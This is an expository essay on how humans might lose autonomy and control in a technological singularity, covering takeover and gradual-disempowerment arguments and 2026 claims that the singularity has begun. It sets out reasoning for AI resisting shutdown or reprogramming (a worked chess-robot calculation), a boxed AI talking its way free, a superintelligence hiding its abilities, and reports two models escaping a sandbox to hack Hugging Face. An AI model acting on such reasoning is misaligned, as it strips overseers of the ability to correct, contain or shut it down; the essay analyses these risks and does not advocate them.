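# Loss of human autonomy and control in technological singularity scenarios

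## What the singularity is and what people could lose in it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change too fast for people to foresee or steer. The name comes from mathematics, and the idea goes back at least to the 1950s. Much of the writing about it concerns human extinction, but people could also live through a singularity, in safety and even in luxury, and no longer direct their own lives or the world. Writers disagree about how this loss of control might happen and whether anyone can prevent it, and some think people should welcome it.

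### Four accounts of the singularity

The word first appears in a memorial essay, *John von Neumann*, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, a founder of game theory and of modern computing. They had discussed technology's accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit and comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam did not say whether either man meant this technical sense, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines. It immediately follows an account of von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and that people might stop valuing abstract science.

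The machines arrived with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes only a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
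3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the step would repeat.
5. So machine intelligence would rise in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. A machine might be better than every living engineer and still be unable to design its own successor, or each improvement might be smaller and harder to make than the last. The argument also leaves open how long each round of improvement would take. Researchers now call the repeating step recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He also thought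 that human survival depended on building it early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most later writers say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine", meaning an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every intellectual task. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was more interested in what anyone could know about the world after such an AI existed than in how quickly it would improve. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran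 such trials much faster than people do would be as far from us as we are from other animals. He thought novelists had already met this problem when they tried to extrapolate technology honestly. They felt "an opaque wall across the future", because a writer cannot write the thoughts of a character much cleverer than any human.

AI was only one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described. He also listed computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He therefore took von Neumann to be describing very fast ordinary progress rather than a singularity in this sense. Vinge said he would be surprised if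 greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, and dated the event by projecting the steady acceleration of technology forward. He predicted that AI would match human intelligence around 2029 and that the singularity would follow around 2045, with people merging with their machines. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That description fits poorly with Kurzweil's method, which extends a smooth curve through the singularity and beyond. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that the popular definitions contradict one another, and the clearest case is the conflict between Kurzweil's method and Vinge's view that nobody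 can see past the singularity.

The risk to human control depends heavily on which account is right. If Good is right, the danger is speed, because a self-reinforcing process may finish before any institution has discussed it. Vinge's version would be troubling even if it happened slowly, because people cannot steer towards outcomes they cannot picture. Kurzweil's version leaves decades of visible warning. In von Neumann's version, at least as Ulam reported it, change alone is enough to end human affairs as people know them, even if nothing surpasses human intelligence.

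### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

In 2026 several well-known technology executives announced that the singularity had started. They were not all announcing the same thing.

Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, said in a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January. He called it a point of no return, like the event horizon around a black hole, and argued that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially. By February he saw the beginning of the singularity in a social network on which AI programs talk to one another, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. In July he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*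 (2026). It is hard to turn that remark into a test of whether the singularity has begun, because even pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic.

"We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in search of material to complete the test. In a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had argued that the transformation would be gradual, with each new ability soon becoming routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this as a singularity that begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal.

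In an interview released on 6 December, however, Altman described the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity". One way to reconcile the two remarks is that in July he was talking about what AI could already do, and in December about full recursive self-improvement. He was not confident that such self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted AI companies to accept common limits on its speed and extent. A week earlier, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports his reason, which is similar to Vinge's thinking. He wanted people to still be able to understand what is happening and make good predictions about the future, since what they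 cannot understand may also be harder to control. Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, date the start of the singularity to 1 January. At a company event in the spring, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison was already counting the days and had declared the previous one "day 119 of the singularity". In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) gave the 1 January date, conceded that the term was fuzzy, and said the company had "simply" seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start firms. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler,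 2026) made the letter public the same day.

That claim is far more modest than Musk's, and it can be checked against data. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, and sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year. An analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% growth in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. These figures show a change, but a boom in one-person businesses does not require greater-than-human intelligence, so it would not count as a singularity by Vinge's standard.

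Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he said (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), meaning that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole to a pace that people will find hard to follow. He argued that new ideas had been getting harder to find for half a century, as countries employed more and more researchers and got less from each. AI could reverse that, he argued, because it does some of the researchers' work itself. He pointed to solutions of long-standing mathematical problems in which AI systems supplied core insights, to viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and to AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

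Clark quoted Vinge, but the change he says has begun is mainly an acceleration, which is closer to von Neumann's idea. His examples support that claim, but they do not show that people have lost control of research. When Axios surveyed the field in August, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing that the leading models depend on. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group made a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, saying that the models were pursuing a task people had assigned and set no goals of their own, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

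Other AI leaders have hedged. Kahn reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Sanders notes that many researchers doubt that a very fast rise is close, citing limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. There is no agreed threshold that would settle the matter. The people making the announcements either sell AI or, in Stripe's case, handle payments for companies that do.

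### Autonomy, control and relevance

"Losing control" in the singularity could mean losing several different things, and people arguing about it often switch between them. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them, with real options and without manipulation. Collective control is people's ability to decide together, and later to change, how their economy, state and culture are run. Relevance means that other people need what one can do.

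People could lose any one of autonomy, relevance and collective control while keeping the other two. A nurse in a rich city run by AI systems might live well, choose her own friends, studies and religion, and have patients who insist on a human nurse. If she could vote but the systems followed their own plan regardless of the result, she would have autonomy and relevance but no share in collective control. If the voters regained their power but an AI companion played on her fears to choose her opinions, job and husband, she would share in collective control and her patients would still need her, but she would have little autonomy. If she instead kept her autonomy and her vote still counted, but machines nursed so well that nobody asked for her, she would lose her relevance. She would then be in much the same position as someone who lives on inherited money in a democracy today, which many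 people would not call a tragedy.

Losses of autonomy, control and relevance may be harder to separate in practice. If AI companions manipulated every voter in a city, the city would govern itself in name only, so enough lost autonomy becomes lost control. Whether losing relevance also leads to losing control is more contested. Governments have usually needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that no longer needed them might have less reason to listen to them.

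In 1993, Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He also cited the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. In Vinge's best case, people who chose to remain unaltered, the "stay-behinds", would be treated kindly and perhaps given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. They would have comfort and private freedom but no actual command. Because the appearance would be convincing, asking them whether they felt in control would not reveal the loss.

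Mathematics already offers an example of lost relevance. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that some mathematicians grieved for the lost chance of human achievement and questioned the point of going on, while others saw months or years of work ahead in understanding the proofs. Mathematicians kept their votes and their freedom to do mathematics. Von Neumann had feared that people would stop caring about abstract science, but these mathematicians cared as much as ever, and a machine produced the results before they did.

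Stripe acknowledged a fear that AI would bring unemployment, centralization of power, or both, and said it hoped to protect "economic autonomy". Altman's stated concern in December was that people should "be in control of the future".

### How people might lose control, or keep it

Disempowerment here means that most or all people lose collective control, even if they remain safe and comfortable. In a takeover, AI systems seize control against people's will. Gradual disempowerment happens without a seizure, as companies, governments and households replace people with AI through many separate decisions, each reasonable on its own, until human choices no longer steer society as a whole. Control could also pass to a few people who use AI so that they no longer need everyone else's labour or consent. Vinge touched on this danger when he warned that amplifying individual minds would create "a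 rather sinister elite".

In a handover, people would deliberately transfer lasting authority over humanity's direction to AI systems they judged trustworthy. Supporters regard this as a wise use of human control, perhaps the last important one. The view opposed to all these scenarios is that people can stay in charge, either because AI will remain a tool or because, as Altman now proposes, people will agree in time on how far to let it surpass them.

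## The view that superintelligent machines would take control

Alan Turing expected machines to take over fourteen years before Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion. Turing (1951) reasoned in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872 about a society that has destroyed its machines for fear of becoming their servant.

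It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant this. According to *Irony with a Point*, a study of his remarks, he was discussing how people, especially intellectuals who feared for their jobs, would feel about such machines. In another warning that year, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined people staying in control of machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

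Good was more hopeful, but only if the first ultraintelligent machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Writers who quote him often drop this condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is demanding because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust it before they could control it.

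In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed that there should eventually be only one superintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain could have no motives by pointing out that a homing missile behaves as if it had one. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote this in a biographical note that Barrat obtained after Good's death. He now thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

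Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge doubted both methods in the conference version of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years for every minute the masters spent on a decision, and could eventually devise "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. The escape he described works only if people act on advice they cannot fully check, but if they ignored all of the machine's advice, they would gain nothing from building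 it.

### Why a harmless goal could lead to a takeover

Turing, Good and Vinge said little about why a machine would resist people in the first place. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, offered an explanation in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. With their additions, the case has four premises:

1. Capability gives power. A system that far surpassed people at science, planning and persuasion could get its way against their opposition.
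2. Power is useful for most final goals, so a capable system would tend to seek it whatever its final goal happened to be.
3. Nobody can yet set an AI system's goals reliably, so a superintelligence would probably have goals its makers did not intend.
4. A leading system could gain an advantage that nobody could afterwards reverse.

If all four hold, people who build a superintelligence with current methods should expect to permanently lose control of it, and then of their shared future.

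The claim that power is useful for most goals is part of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) identifies five instrumental goals that would help with a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. If he is right, someone who knew nothing about a superintelligence's final goal could still predict some of its behaviour.

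Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that unless its designers were very careful, a sufficiently powerful chess-playing robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would also resist if someone tried to make it play checkers as well, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

A hypothetical example shows how the resistance follows from the goal. Suppose the robot always does whatever leads to the most games of chess, and can expect to play 100,000 in its working life. Its owners decide to reprogram it to divide its time equally between chess and checkers. If it lets them, it will play 50,000 games of chess. The reprogrammed robot would be satisfied with that, but the robot must choose before the change, while its only goal is still chess. If it blocks the change, it plays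 all 100,000 games. If it tries and fails, the owners scrap it and it plays none. Resistance is then the better choice whenever its chance of success is above one half. If the owners instead mean to switch the robot off for good, cooperating yields no games, so resistance is the better choice even if its chance of success is slight.

This calculation involves no fear of death or hostility to the owners. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that disables its own off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* The calculation also shows why good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence that a strong one will behave well. The chess robot would accept the checkers program if resistance had a 10% chance of success but fight it if the chance were 90%. Bostrom describes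 an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years while cooperation produced the most digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, while some adults at his lectures stood up and screamed at him. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, made a calmer objection in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of options it searches. Those options are all chess moves, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider stopping someone from unplugging it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it is much less reassuring about a system that can write code, send messages or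 move around a building, because interfering with its own shutdown is then one of the options it can compare. The two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had options of that kind.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence would not necessarily be too wise to devote itself to playing chess or calculating pi. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so bad goals could still be unlikely.

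People who now argue that a takeover is likely point to how companies make AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out the reasoning in *The Problem* (2025). Developers of modern AI systems choose a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and they have little insight into what the network ends up pursuing. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI's goals might likewise match its developers' intentions in training but diverge from them later. Engineers find such faults in most products by trial and error, but they might not get a second attempt with a system that could win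 control.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority in technology and other sources of power great enough to dominate the world. Such a lead would make a takeover irreversible, because an agency that had it could stop everyone else from catching up. The result would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) stresses that a singleton could be good. A democratic world republic would count as one, and it could end arms races that separate states cannot. A bad singleton, however, would lack the checks that limit the damage a bad state can do today. Its citizens could not emigrate, no neighbour could invade or outcompete it, and no better society would exist to inspire reform. He thought it might last for ever if it had advanced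 surveillance and mind control.

### Extinction, or survival without control

MIRI's leaders expect the takeover to kill everyone. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that this will happen if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* traces that conclusion to the problem of alignment, since the two men believe that nobody really knows how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. *The Problem*, which their colleague Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and both men reviewed, puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic on 1 April 2022, when he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's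 new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

The four premises imply only a loss of control, and extinction needs a further argument. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with unintended goals would have uses for the air, sunlight and matter that people need to live. It would also have a reason to remove people, because they could build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Even if people posed no threat to it, its factories could multiply so fast that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

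Some economists' reasoning suggests instead that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners, because under the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one. For example, when cars replaced horses, people turned the surplus horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them.

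Predicting disempowerment requires fewer assumptions than predicting extinction. An AI might take control but spare people because it cared slightly about them or preferred not to face their weapons. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. People could live well and even govern their own planet, but they would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy.

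Survivors could at least hope to regain control, unless they lived under a stable singleton. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise remain almost undetectable in daily life. Vinge thought extinction might not be "the scariest possibility", given how people treat animals. He imagined minds of roughly human ability serving as components of much larger ones.

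### From AI power to human disempowerment

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire great power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He thinks the quickest argument for that loss fails because it uses "power" in two senses: power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, and power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power-to, in the form of money, energy or technology, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich, and the patients become healthier and can do more. Illegitimate power over others does come at their expense, but the argument has not yet established that AI systems would seek it.

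Bales also distinguishes three possible meanings of "human disempowerment". Domination is subjection to illegitimate power, such as power that its holder can use without regard to people's interests. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which overlaps with the loss of personal autonomy. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilization. It is close to the loss of collective control, but rule by one human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement, because a human would still be directing civilization.

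One way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would seek power over people after all, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this works only within a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. AI systems below it could not control people, and those far above it would have no reason to, since they would gain little from human workers and have little to fear from human opponents. The repair also works best if force is more profitable than trade, and between nations it often is not, since war can be expensive even for the winner.

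The other repair does not assume that AI systems want to control anyone. They might take so much land, energy and material that people could no longer run a civilization, or even feed themselves. This seems the stronger of Bales's two arguments, because it applies no matter how far AI surpasses people. It does require at least some AI systems to have what he calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, without limit, has such a goal. If it aims only to advise within the next minute on whether to buy a particular share, it has little use for more land, energy or material.

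Bostrom tried to show that even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek resources without limit. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could, once it had made them, acquire more resources to keep checking the count, since each check would make success very slightly more probable. The example depends on the AI pursuing every gain in certainty, however small, and having no competing goals, so it doesn't apply to an AI that would stop checking once it was nearly certain.

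Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether developers will build systems that stop once their task is done. MIRI expects commercial pressure to work against this, because customers want AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, which require persistence. That is a good reason to expect persistent systems, but a persistent system need not have unlimited ambition. An engineer may spend ten years overcoming obstacles to build a bridge, then stop when it opens. Bales concludes that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if one accepts Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

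### Whether intelligence would be enough

Many critics of the takeover argument object that intelligence is not power. The cleverest people rarely run countries. A plan also needs materials, allies and time, and opponents can disrupt it. Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against an AI that used force, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and that they would have other AI systems to help them. Even if those systems were less capable than the attacker, they might narrow the gap between it and people. If several advanced systems were competing for power, people might ally themselves with some against the rest. Bostrom accepts part of this objection, saying that powerful rivals complicate an agent's reasons for seeking resources in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

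MIRI describes what it regards as the least that a superintelligence could do. It imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but it expects them to need fewer experiments. Engineers who design space probes plan carefully and rely on simulations because they cannot tolerate many failures, and a very fast mind could treat every project that way. It could also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much more quickly than large equipment can. MIRI adds that a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it was ready to win.

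Such a system could also start with power that people had given it. Bales's list of conditions for a takeover includes people voluntarily handing AI systems a great deal of power, and companies already use AI to trade stocks, while armed forces use it to operate drones. This weakens the comparison with clever people who lack influence, since an AI could begin with access that most of them never get.

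The reply is less convincing about rivals. MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century, but that comparison assumes a gap of a thousand years. If other AI systems were only a few months behind the leader, its speed of thought would give it a much smaller advantage over them than over people. To take control, either one system would have to pull far ahead before the others could respond, which depends on how fast AI can improve itself, or the systems would have to act together. Bales raises the possibility that they would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans. In 1962, Good wrote that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, and he welcomed the prospect as a possible route to world government.

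## The view that people would give up control step by step

People might also lose control without any machine trying to take it. An early statement of this idea appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy later quoted the manifesto's passage on machines at length.

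Kaczynski assumed that computer scientists would build machines that do everything better than people. He thought humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had no practical choice but to accept their decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Meanwhile, society would grow so complicated that nobody could make the decisions that kept it running. People could not then turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

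Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. A tiny elite would run the large systems and would not need anyone else's work. The elite might kill everyone else if it were ruthless, but a kind elite would meet their physical needs, give them harmless hobbies and use psychological or biological engineering to remove their wish for power. He said such people might be happy, but he compared their status to that of domestic animals.

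Kurzweil quoted the passage in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and named Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. He granted that Kaczynski had a case about the damage industry does, but thought there were too many people and too little nature left for anyone to go back to it. In the book, Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with their machines and living almost forever. People who merged would have no separate machines to depend on, but anyone who declined would still face the problem Kaczynski described.

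In 1998, Kurzweil gave part of the book to Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He read it as a warning about unintended consequences in complex systems, such as the resistant bacteria produced by overuse of antibiotics. When he raised his worries with Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis replied that people would merge with robots gradually and would get used to the changes. Hillis seemed at peace with the idea, but for anyone who fears a slow loss of control, people getting used to it is part of the problem. Joy did not take the argument about dependence much further, because he was more afraid of self-replicating machines and engineered diseases.

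Dependence alone is not a loss of control. A modern city cannot switch off its electricity without disaster, but its people can still change who runs the grid, what fuel it burns and what it charges. Kaczynski also claims that nobody would understand the decisions, which is more worrying. Even then, people might tell the machines what they wanted and leave them to work out how to provide it, as patients do with surgeons. His argument therefore needs a reason why the results would drift away from what people want.

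### Measurable goals and forgotten skills

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave a reason people might give up control gradually in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Christiano worried about the gap between those goals and what people care about. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime.

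One of Christiano's examples was a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first, the best way to do this may be to police well. Once the system has exhausted the honest improvements, it can still raise its score by hiding failures, discouraging complaints and giving residents a false sense of security. For a while, people would notice such abuses and correct the measure or forbid the worst tricks. Christiano expected that as more of society came to work this way, these repairs would become too hard for human reasoning. People would then need AI systems to make them, and those systems would also be working towards measurable targets. Investors might believe that their money was changing the world because their advisers had become very good at convincing them. He called this outcome going out "with a whimper". The other half of his essay describes AI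 systems that learn to seek influence, and is closer to the takeover argument.

In Christiano's slow failure, people lose control because machines pursue a poor substitute for what people want. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell worried that people could lose control even of machines that reliably did what people wanted, a danger he called enfeeblement. Civilization has lasted because each generation has taught the next, which Russell estimated has taken about a trillion person-years of learning over human history. If machines could run civilization by themselves, people would no longer have a practical reason to make that effort. A student might sensibly decide not to spend ten years learning medicine if a machine could already do a doctor's work. If every student did the same, eventually nobody could check the machine's diagnoses, practise without it or teach the subject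 again.

Russell thought the remedy would have to be cultural, with people valuing ability and independence for their own sake, because better machines would only give them less reason to study. Millions of people still study chess decades after a computer beat the world champion, which gives some grounds for hope. But they play for fun, and few would learn tax law or sewage engineering for that reason.

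### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a step-by-step loss of control. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilization even if AI improved without a sudden jump in ability and AI systems made no coordinated attempt to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but that this is neither automatic nor inherent. People keep these systems serving them partly through explicit control, as when they vote or choose one product over another. They also have implicit control, because the systems cannot work without their labour and thought. An employer has to offer terms that someone will accept, and a general has to give orders that soldiers will obey. The researchers think that people underestimate implicit control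 because no society has ever been without it.

If AI does more of the work, implicit control weakens directly. Explicit control may weaken too, even if nobody changes the constitution. A consumer without an income has little say over what companies make, and a vote matters only while officials have some reason to respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues add that parts of society already reward behaviour that is bad for people, and that AI systems might respond to those rewards more effectively than people do. For example, a company that earns money from screen time may already have a reason to keep people watching for longer than is good for them, and a more capable AI system would be better at doing so.

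The researchers accept that states have seized property, revoked rights and organized genocide even while they depended entirely on people. But those states needed people to carry out their policies, which left people some influence, and states that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A state or economy that ran without people would lack these limits.

This argument avoids most of the premises that Bostrom and MIRI need. It doesn't require an AI system to have goals that its makers did not intend, or a single system to pull far ahead of the rest. It also holds that competition drives people out, whereas one of the more reassuring replies to the takeover argument is that rival AI systems might keep one another in check. But it relies heavily on the political and historical claim that institutions treat people well largely because they need them. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas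 and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is a position paper, so it defends a view and does not report an experiment.

### The economy, the state and culture

People influence the economy mainly by earning and spending. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and companies pay those wages because they need workers. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others. AI might learn those other tasks too, perhaps faster than people could retrain. Companies would have reason to replace managers as well as workers, since waiting for a person to approve every decision would slow down a system that could act in seconds. As wages became a smaller share of total income, companies would earn less by selling to ordinary households and more by supplying other companies, governments and the owners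 of AI.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The researchers think a government that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. It could also rule with fewer human helpers. Officials today can leak a document or delay an order they think is wrong, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI system that did their jobs obediently would remove those checks, and AI could also give the state far more power to watch people and shape their opinions. Many people hope alignment will make AI obedient, so in this case a well-aligned system could make the loss of collective control worse.

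The mechanism in culture is less familiar. Until recently, every song, slogan, religion and political idea could survive only if people passed it on. A belief that quickly ruined everyone who held it would have trouble spreading, because few people would be left to share it. AI systems can now produce culture, decide who sees it and discuss it with people or with one another. If they did most of this, ideas could spread because they suited those systems, even if they harmed people. Someone who gets most of their conversation from an AI also has fewer chances to form opinions with other people. The cultural mechanism seems to be the most speculative part of the argument, since people would still choose much of what they read and watch, and harmful ideas already spread without AI.

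Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one of these systems weakens the defences in the others. This makes it harder for people to use one system to repair another, for example by asking the state to protect jobs or by shaming companies into keeping their staff. Suppose a government taxes companies that replace workers and uses the money to support the unemployed. The companies that have gained most from AI can spend some of their profits on lobbying and on persuading voters that the tax makes the country poorer. If the government gives way, those companies grow richer and can spend more on the next campaign. If it keeps the tax, people have an income, but they depend on the government for money they once earned by working. The government in turn depends on the companies for revenue, which gives it more reason to listen to them.

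That example does not prove that every defence would fail, since governments have taxed and broken up very rich companies before, sometimes against fierce lobbying. According to the argument, however, those governments acted while companies still needed workers and customers, and while governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. People might find it much harder to restrain such companies after losing influence in every area at once.

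### How a small advantage adds up

Kulveit and colleagues say that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who do not. The pressure need not be strong for this to happen. Imagine two groups of firms that each have half of a market. The firms in one group keep a person in every decision and grow at 5% a year. The firms in the other let AI decide, and grow at 8%. After *t* years, the share of the market that belongs to the firms with human decision-makers is

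1.05^*t* / (1.05^*t* + 1.08^*t*).

After one year their share has slipped from 50% to 49.3%, which hardly anyone would notice. It is 43% after ten years and 36% after twenty. After thirty years these firms have grown to 4.3 times their original size, but the others have grown to ten times theirs, so the share is down to about 30%. If nothing changes, it falls to about 16% after sixty years. During this time no firm has closed, dismissed anyone or changed its policy on human decisions.

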